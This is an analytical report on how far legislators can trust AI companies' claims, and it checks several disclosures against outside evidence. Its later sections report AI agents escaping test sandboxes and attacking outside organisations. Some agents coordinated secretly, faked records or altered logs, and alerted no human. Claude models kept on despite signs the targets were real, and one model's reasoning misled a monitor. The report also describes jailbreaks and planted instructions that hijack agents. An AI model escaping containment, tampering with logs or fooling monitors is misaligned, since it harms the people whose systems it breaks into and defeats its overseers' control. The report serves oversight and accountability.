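On many questions about a company's internal models, no opponent has the evidence, but the legislator can pay for her own check. Rasmusen (1993) argues in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* that politicians would like to rely on what lobbyists know without verifying it, but lobbyists would have little reason to be truthful if politicians never verified anything.

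Legislators can deter a company from making false claims by checking only some of its claims. If the company would lose nine times as much from being caught in a false claim as it would gain from getting away with one, it should expect to lose by making false claims once legislators check more than one claim in ten. This works only if a check is likely to catch a false claim and the company is actually penalized. For AI, catching false claims depends on bodies such as CAISI having access to the models, and penalizing them depends on legislators remembering who misled them.

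### Lobbying as help for allies

These theories all treat a briefing as an attempt to change the listener's mind. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that most lobbying has another purpose. The paper notes that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to persuade or to buy votes. The contributions are also puzzlingly small. One study it cites found that farm groups raised theirs by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill.

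Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about more issues than their staff can handle, while lobbyists specialise in a few. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft amendments, speeches and news of how colleagues will vote lets a friendly legislator work on the lobbyist's issue with less effort. They compared this help to a matching grant, because the legislator has to put in some of her own staff's time to use it. Her office therefore does more on that issue and may do less on others. She acts as if she were working for the company, although she is pursuing her own goals.

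They predicted that lobbyists would concentrate on their strongest allies, especially committee leaders, who can get the most done with the same help. Lobbyists would avoid opponents and seldom approach undecided legislators. Serlin and You (2026) apply the theory to trade policy, which includes export controls. They write that the usual view of trade lobbying as an exchange of favours does not fit a large body of evidence.

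Some AI lobbying fits the theory well. Anthropic argued for chip controls to a House committee created to address competition with China. The aides on the Austin trip worked for people who were already writing AI legislation. In such cases, a legislator's citation of a company's finding when she introduces a bill is little evidence that the finding is convincing, because she might have wanted the bill anyway and the company simply did the research for her.

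In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the bias between allies is small, so a company can speak fairly precisely to a friendly office, and that office can reasonably believe it. The office then repeats the claim to colleagues who want different things, often without mentioning the company. A colleague who would have discounted the claim from a lobbyist may accept it from a fellow member of Congress. If she knows it came from the company, she should discount it for the company's bias as well as the member's.

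Trahan's support for preemption is harder for the theory to explain, because she says the announcement of Mythos motivated her, which looks like persuasion. Hall and Deardorff accepted that persuasion sometimes happens but thought the conditions for it were uncommon. Those conditions may be more common in AI, where few legislators understand the technology and many may not have a settled view for lobbyists to subsidise.

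Hall and Deardorff also assumed that legislators can easily tell what a lobbyist wants, because interest groups commit themselves publicly through testimony and reports. They added that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill. But an office that allied with Anthropic because of its June 2026 framework could have ended up helping advance the weaker October draft without anyone lying to it.

### Finding, inference and version

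When a company ends a briefing with a policy request, it claims that the finding is true, that the finding supports a certain kind of policy, and that the company's version of that policy is the best one. Legislators need different grounds for believing each claim.

The company's credibility matters most for the finding, because the legislator usually wasn't there when the company ran the test. It matters much less for the step from finding to policy, because she can examine the reasoning herself. Clark's reasons for linking DeepSeek's refusal rates to chip controls, for example, are equally sound or unsound whoever gives them. She may still need facts to judge them, such as how many chips a training run takes, and the company's interest matters again for any facts she gets from the company.

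A company has the most room to serve itself when it chooses which version of a policy to support, because a finding about danger rarely settles the details. Mythos's hacking skill may justify letting the government block models, but it does not settle whether a judge should have to approve each order first. A company can report its tests accurately and still use them to promote the version that suits it.

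A strong finding can make the whole argument seem stronger than it is. Suppose a legislator is 90% sure that a company's finding is true. She thinks that if it is true, there is a 70% chance that it justifies some new policy, and that if it does, there is a 40% chance that the company's proposal is the best one. The chance that all three steps of the company's argument hold is then about 25%, though the policy may still be right for other reasons.

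## Have the disclosures proved accurate when outsiders checked them?

The 90% in that example was an assumption. A legislator needs some basis for choosing such a number, such as how earlier claims turned out. Anthropic made five of the best-known claims about AI dangers between 2023 and 2026, the last jointly with OpenAI, and outsiders have had some chance to check each one. The oldest was a forecast, and the other four mostly reported things the companies said they had already found.

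### The 2023 forecast about biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI might soon enable many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. The study examined whether AI could supply the expert knowledge that some steps in making a biological weapon require and that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to fill in all of them, unless developers added safeguards.

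Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, and to require new models to pass safety tests before release. He also asked for more money for the science of testing and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the tests. He acknowledged that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and said this might be necessary. Such a slowdown would have hurt Anthropic as well as its rivals.

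Senators could check little because Amodei described the findings only in outline. He offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. He added that the officials and researchers Anthropic had already briefed all found the results worrying, but their reaction did not independently confirm the findings.

Amodei called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation". By his figures, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind a model grows by a factor of 6 to 20 each year, or 32 to 8,000 over two to three years. He did not explain why any amount of growth in that range would be enough to supply the missing biological knowledge.

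The RAND Corporation, whose chief executive Amodei cited as having similar concerns, published a test in January 2024 in which teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot's help. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. This fits Amodei's description of the 2023 models as unreliable.

The period he had forecast began in July 2025. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it reserves for models that might substantially help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was that capable, but had not established that it was. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, also without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. These safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate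 biologists, which suggests that both companies took the danger seriously. But the decisions do not show that the forecast was right, because each company acted while unsure what its model could do.

Tests of what people can do with the models have given mixed results. In Anthropic's own trial, people who used Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those written by people with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In that test, held in the summer of 2025, about 5% of those with access to AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat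 better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.6.

Both results may be right, because a model can improve a written plan that a beginner still can't carry out. Amodei's testimony was about missing knowledge, not practical skill. The laboratory trial also covers only the start of his forecast period. Claude's pathogen scores had been rising fast, so a trial with the models of July 2026 might have had a different result.

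This evidence supports Amodei's forecast that models would learn much more of the relevant biology, but it does not show that they can supply "all the missing pieces". A firmer verdict is hard to reach because he did not say how large a "substantial" risk was, and his forecast applied only if developers failed to add safeguards, which they later added. Years without an attack are therefore only weak evidence against his forecast. A senator could have asked him for a probability and for a test that would settle the matter, such as whether novices using a model without safeguards would complete a given set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices working without any model.

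### The Chinese espionage campaign

Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure was about something that had already happened, so outsiders should have been able to check it sooner. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, cited it to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on December 2, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Graham, another Anthropic employee, described it in more detail at a House hearing on December 17. The official record of that hearing is *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

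Graham said that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party had used Claude against about 30 foreign governments and global companies. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, equivalent to a ten-person team under one human manager. He also said that most of the attempted break-ins failed, and that Claude often made things up, including login details and successes, so the operators had to check its results. He added that people still had to approve the important steps and that the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques.

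Chhabra had left out nearly all of these limits, although he mentioned that humans made the strategic decisions. He told senators that the AI had found vulnerabilities by itself, exploited them, and documented the credentials it stole. His statement did not mention that most of the attempts failed or that Claude invented some of its results.

Soon after Anthropic published the original report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Kevin Beaumont and other outside security researchers criticised it for containing no indicators of compromise. Security teams need these technical traces to search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had overstated the AI's speed by a factor of hundreds. It first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected text, which Chhabra used,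 says thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

According to Graham, Anthropic shared the indicators privately with partners, including other frontier developers, notified the affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. This makes fabrication less likely, because many informed people could have contradicted a false story told to Congress, but it does not let legislators check the details. Graham said Anthropic attributed the attack to China because of the network the attackers used to hide, their choice of targets, and their working hours, which matched the Chinese workday down to lunch breaks and national holidays. The hours are weak evidence, since other people keep similar hours and an attacker can imitate them. The network evidence could be much stronger, but Anthropic did not publish it.

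Several apparent confirmations relied on the same report. When Garbarino and colleagues invited Anthropic to testify, they took their account of the campaign from that report. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* quoted the report's "high confidence" that China was responsible.

Royal Hansen of Google gave the House hearing more independent evidence. He said Google's threat intelligence team had seen attackers move within the previous year from using AI for routine tasks to deploying malware that uses AI models while it runs, a development he called "nascent". His evidence supports Graham's claim that attackers had begun to use AI in real operations, but not his estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in this one. Later British tests of Anthropic's Mythos model made that degree of autonomy more plausible. The identity of the attackers and the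 extent of Claude's role still appear to rest on Anthropic's own investigation.

The two witnesses asked for overlapping policies. Graham wanted Congress to write CAISI into law. He also argued for better channels for companies and the government to share intelligence about misuse, more use of AI by defenders, and continued chip controls. Chhabra put chip controls first and asked for tighter restrictions on chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese companies' access to American models, and voluntary standards shared with allies.

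The campaign best supports the case for intelligence sharing, because attackers banned by one company can move to another company's model, and the second company will catch them sooner if the first has shared what it knows.

Graham argued for chip controls by saying that they had held back Chinese AI, so Chinese operators had to use an American model, where Anthropic could detect them. He said that if China gets equally good models, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." This is a reasonable concern, but Graham did not show that the attackers lacked an alternative, and he also said that many available models could soon carry out such an attack.

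His argument also conflicts somewhat with Chhabra's request to limit access to American models. If Americans gain an "enormous strategic advantage" when Chinese operators use systems they can watch, Congress should hesitate before driving Chinese users elsewhere. Anthropic could answer that a ban on openly Chinese companies would not drive away hackers, who conceal who they are, but then the ban would do little to stop espionage. Anthropic extended its own ban to Chinese-owned companies worldwide in September 2025, the same month it detected the campaign.

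### Anthropic's claims about DeepSeek

CAISI published its own evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, three months after Clark told the House select committee about Anthropic's tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with three OpenAI models and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

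| Subject | Clark's claim | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | R1 and R1-0528 each about six months behind at release | Best US model ahead of V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Dangerous requests | R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 biological questions; two Claude models refused 13 and 12 | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak; US models complied with 8% |
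| Political bias | R1 moderated content in line with Communist Party restrictions | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as US models |
| Help with pathogens | R1-0528 scored about 22 out of 100; Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80 | None among the key findings |

CAISI broadly confirmed Clark's claims in the first three rows, but it did not repeat Anthropic's tests, and the two sets of results on dangerous requests measure different things. Anthropic counted refusals of biological questions that experts considered concerning, while CAISI tested openly malicious requests using a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

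That difference may explain why the American models did so much better in CAISI's test. CAISI's 8% comes closer than Clark's figures to supporting Representative Stevens's belief that models like Claude consistently refuse dangerous requests, at least when the bad intent is obvious. Neither result measures a model's overall safety.

CAISI sells no models, but it was not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Clark had also asked Congress to give CAISI more money. None of this shows that its staff skewed the tests. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, any competent laboratory can test the same models, which protects a legislator better than CAISI's independence does.

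CAISI's additional findings do little to support Clark's main request, which was for chip controls. Software agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details. These findings give agencies and businesses a good reason not to use DeepSeek, which would benefit American developers, but they have little to do with how many chips China can buy.

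Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" could make chip controls seem less urgent. But CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Weak safeguards matter more when more people use a model, even if it is not the most capable one.

### Mythos and the charge of marketing

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and it later used the claim to argue for a legal power to block dangerous models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". As a rival, Altman had a reason to look for flaws in the claim, but also to disparage it even if he found none.

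The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported Anthropic's account of Mythos's skill. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models". Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

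In May, a newer version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one in 3 of 10, according to the institute's figures in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The increase from three to six on the first simulation is not strong evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The result on the second simulation is more persuasive because no model had solved it before.

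The institute itself had underestimated how fast AI was improving at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

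The simulated networks in these tests had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results do not show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company's network. The tests were also not a check on Anthropic's claim about thousands of vulnerabilities, because breaking into a practice network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in real software.

The people who maintain the software are better placed to check that claim, and their results have varied. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in April that its latest release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. A Mythos scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, listed five confirmed vulnerabilities, but the team led by Daniel Stenberg judged that only one was real, and that it was minor. Curl is far smaller than a browser, and other AI tools had already searched it. The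 two cases show that Mythos could find real flaws in large numbers, but that a model's list of "confirmed" flaws needs checking before anyone counts them.

US officials also acted as if they believed the claim. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, citing security. It was also considering government review of new models before release, an idea Trump's officials had mocked when Biden's administration adopted it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models.

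This is better evidence than praise from an ally. The administration was defending its decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk in court, and taking Mythos seriously meant reversing its own position on AI safety. Officials could still have overestimated the model, but they had no obvious reason to help Anthropic advertise it.

Tests of Mythos cannot settle Altman's charge about Anthropic's motives, because an accurate warning can also be good marketing. The British results do show that the danger is not limited to Anthropic's model, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also exceeded the institute's trend. That is a reason to set rules for every frontier developer rather than treat Mythos as a special case.

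### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found, through tests of unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected systems, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

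Governments had commented before the companies did. On December 2, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director) warned in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

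The warnings confused people, partly because Anthropic had published separate research on November 30 about a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards. Outside experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

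The clearest confirmation came later on December 3, when Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and involved different algorithms from those in Anthropic's November research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

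The NCSC has the expertise to judge such a finding and sells no AI, so its confirmation is strong evidence that the weaknesses exist. But the confirmation may not be fully independent, because Whitehouse did not say whether his staff had checked the mathematics or relied on American work. He also did not confirm that Anthropic and OpenAI had discovered the weaknesses. That attribution came from the companies, which said two days later that the US announcement referred to their findings.

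The public has much less evidence about how serious the weaknesses are. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials and the two companies coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Everyone involved therefore had a reason to say the public was in no immediate danger. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check without knowing which systems are affected.

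Anthropic's earlier cryptographic work was easier to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack the company found with Mythos on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptographic engineering blog, explains that such an attack is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Anthropic also found a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Modest speed-ups like that one are harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to make sure the theorem describes the right problem.

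A company can sometimes prove that it has a working attack without revealing how the attack works. An outsider creates a new key, keeps the secret part, and challenges the company to recover it. This test would not work for the December findings if the attacks are still too slow to carry out, which may be what the statement that there is no immediate threat means. It would also reveal the affected algorithm to whoever set the challenge. It would be more realistic to let a small group of cleared cryptographers from several countries examine the findings.

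The main request was for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, and the finding supports it well, because replacing a system that relies on weak mathematics with one based on different mathematics removes the weakness. The NCSC also called for urgent action on the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own migrations from several years out to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that would make little sense if they doubted their findings.

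The switch would benefit everyone who relies on the affected cryptography, and some companies would also profit from it. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the government's call. Several of them sell cloud or security services that customers may need to make the change. Specialist suppliers stand to gain even more. One, Quantum XChange, had sent its chief executive to testify beside Graham in December 2025.

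Anthropic and OpenAI gain most directly from a different argument in the statement. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This may be true, but the finding does not prove it. Slowing American research would mainly have deprived defenders of their head start if foreign laboratories would have found the same weaknesses within months, but it would have given everyone more time to replace the vulnerable systems if those laboratories would have needed five years. The companies gave no evidence about which is more likely, and Whitehouse used the word "valid" to describe the discovery, not this argument about research policy.

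### Why the findings fared better than the forecasts

Outsiders broadly confirmed what the companies reported about DeepSeek, Mythos and cryptography. They could check these claims because each concerned something that already existed and that someone outside the company could access. The espionage claim also concerned the past, but only Anthropic and its partners had the evidence. A legislator should therefore ask who else has seen the evidence before trusting a finding more because it concerns the past.

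Forecasts are harder to hold a company to. Graham's written statement in December 2025 included another, that "a country of geniuses in a data center" "may be possible" around the end of 2026. Almost any outcome is consistent with "may be possible", and it is unclear what would count as such a country. Forecasts still matter because Congress cannot wait for a catastrophe before it acts, but a forecast can be wrong even when the test result presented with it is accurate.

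Companies can also understate a danger. The evaluator METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

These five well-known cases are not a random sample of what companies tell legislators. All of them involve Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about Google, Meta or xAI. Companies probably publicise the findings they are surest of, and governments are most likely to test claims that have already caused alarm. Nobody tests what a lobbyist tells one aide in a private meeting, where exaggeration is less likely to be caught. Even a small random sample would prove little. If outsiders checked three randomly chosen findings and confirmed them all, the companies could still be wrong as much as 63% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

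## What do the companies leave out?

A company can mislead legislators with accurate statements if it omits facts that would change their meaning. Outsiders rarely catch this because they seldom learn what the company knew. An exception came in the summer of 2026, when members of Congress sent OpenAI and Anthropic long lists of questions about tests in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies later published much more than they had first disclosed.

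### How the incidents came out

Developers measure a model's hacking skill by asking it to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. They switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking and try to run the exercise in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the outside world.

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an intruder had entered its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. A letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) summarises OpenAI's account. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test, but instead of solving it, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the company's infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, which might have held the answers.

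OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation. A mistake in an outside contractor's setup had left the connection open, so Claude had not needed to escape. The earliest incident dated from April.

To its credit, Anthropic publicly disclosed the incidents a week after it started looking for them, but it had gone three months without noticing the first one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company cannot disclose an incident it has not noticed, so legislators who want to know what it leaves out also need to know what it monitors.

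### What Anthropic told Congress

Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led the effort to get answers in public. On August 10, 29 members signed a letter to OpenAI and 22 signed one to Anthropic, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review. The members asked both companies for logs of what the models had done and for answers within two weeks. In a third letter, also from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), members urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the companies' chief executives. The signers were in the minority party and could not issue subpoenas, so the companies could choose how much to answer.

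The letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) contained 17 questions. In one, the members challenged Anthropic's July explanation, which described the incidents as operational failures because the models believed the internet they had reached was simulated. The members pointed out that the evidence for this belief seemed to be the models' own written reasoning, and that Anthropic's research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour.

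Anthropic told the members in its reply on August 24 that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces this passage of the reply from one of the company's critics. On September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed the questions he thought Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic addressed some of them in later publications.

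| What members asked | The August 24 reply, according to Casar | What Anthropic published later |
|---|---|---|
| Will you release the logs? | No logs | One transcript, from the incident involving Mythos 5 |
| What did the 141,006 runs cover, and were there other incidents? | Not fully answered | The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident |
| How did a model try to get money? | Not fully answered | It tried credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number |
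| Did the models really believe they were in a simulation? | Mentioned experiments but gave little about the results | Detailed results, and a retreat from the July explanation |
| How often did internal models act outside their sandboxes in the past year? | Not addressed | Models had used various sandbox errors in tests, without compromising outside systems |
| Will you pursue self-improving AI before you have guardrails? | Silent | Support for an industry-wide way to slow development |

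On August 31, a week after the reply, Anthropic wrote that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues": the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The sentence in the letter is defensible if read literally. Anthropic later reported finding no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise they were given. But the members had asked whether the models' behaviour was a problem, and a statement about goals did not answer that. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed in October that the letter could have been handled better.

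Anthropic's September assessment also shows how much the reply left out. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the systems it was attacking were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July based on Claude's stated beliefs.

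Some later evidence supported the letter. Anthropic had assured members that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented all three incidents, and Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. In Anthropic's own tests, the hacking filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, while the different filters in its coding product would have blocked two.

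Casar was right to ask about the 141,006 runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed some runs with internet access. The missed runs included a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The summary of the assessment does not give the exact date in August when Anthropic noticed the gap, so the company may not have known about it when it replied to Congress.

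Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known cases is statistically consistent with missing up to about half of all such cases. Claude also carried out the second stage of the review. Anthropic found that one of its newer systems for monitoring Claude would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

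Casar set a second deadline of September 15, and no formal reply to it seems to be public. Anthropic did sign an agreement that lets METR investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives it access to transcripts and staff.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 and answered the members' letter on August 31, a week after their deadline. Casar (2026) wrote back that the reports released that month showed the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first described. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some faked records of their actions or tried to alter the logs, and none alerted a human.

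Agents first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on May 26, almost two months before the company acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued both times. Casar wrote in his letter to Anthropic that an OpenAI team had noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May but that nobody had escalated it.

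Some of the gap between the first account and the later one is excusable, since a company cannot reconstruct the actions of 1,200 agents in a few days. But OpenAI's August 31 reply left out facts that the company should have been able to supply by then. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged earlier episodes in May and June in a footnote, but did not describe them or say how many there were. The company also did not say how it had classified the models' danger under its own safety policy before the test, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident.

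OpenAI pointed to an independent investigation by two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. Casar objected that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They could not examine the message boards that agents had used since May, or the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. An outside review is useful evidence about the period it covers, but a legislator told only that outsiders investigated will probably assume they could look at everything.

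Casar noted that OpenAI had also quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. He asked Anthropic whether it would do the same.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's omissions about the speed of its research are subtler. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with a private one that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly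 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A legislator who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the February report because its low-risk conclusion relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

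METR studied Anthropic unusually closely to make its separate estimate of the speed-up. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

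These figures do not prove Anthropic's public statement wrong. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than 2. Applying the same calculation to the confidence interval gives a range of about 1.4 to 2.4. Progress on an index is also not quite the same as the speed of research, and METR's data extended to later models. The August report was at fault because it gave the public a firm upper limit when its authors thought the true figure might be higher.

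The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

This reason is plausible, because details of how Anthropic uses AI in research would help its competitors, and if faster progress is dangerous, helping them would add to the danger. But stronger evidence that a method speeds up research is also more useful to a rival, so redacting for this reason will tend to remove the most alarming evidence first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish, and wants Congress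 to subpoena the full report. METR cautioned, though, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe roughly what was missing. Readers of an earlier review had less protection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the blocked ones, which legislators would never learn about.

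### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it was answering Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced in June that they had filed confidentially to go public, as CFO Dive reported, and Anthropic's filing became public in October.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if such a filing misstates an important fact or omits one they needed to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. A reply to a letter from a group of legislators carries much less legal risk. The federal law against false statements covers congressional investigations only when a committee or another authorised body conducts them, so it probably did not apply to Anthropic's letter of August 24.

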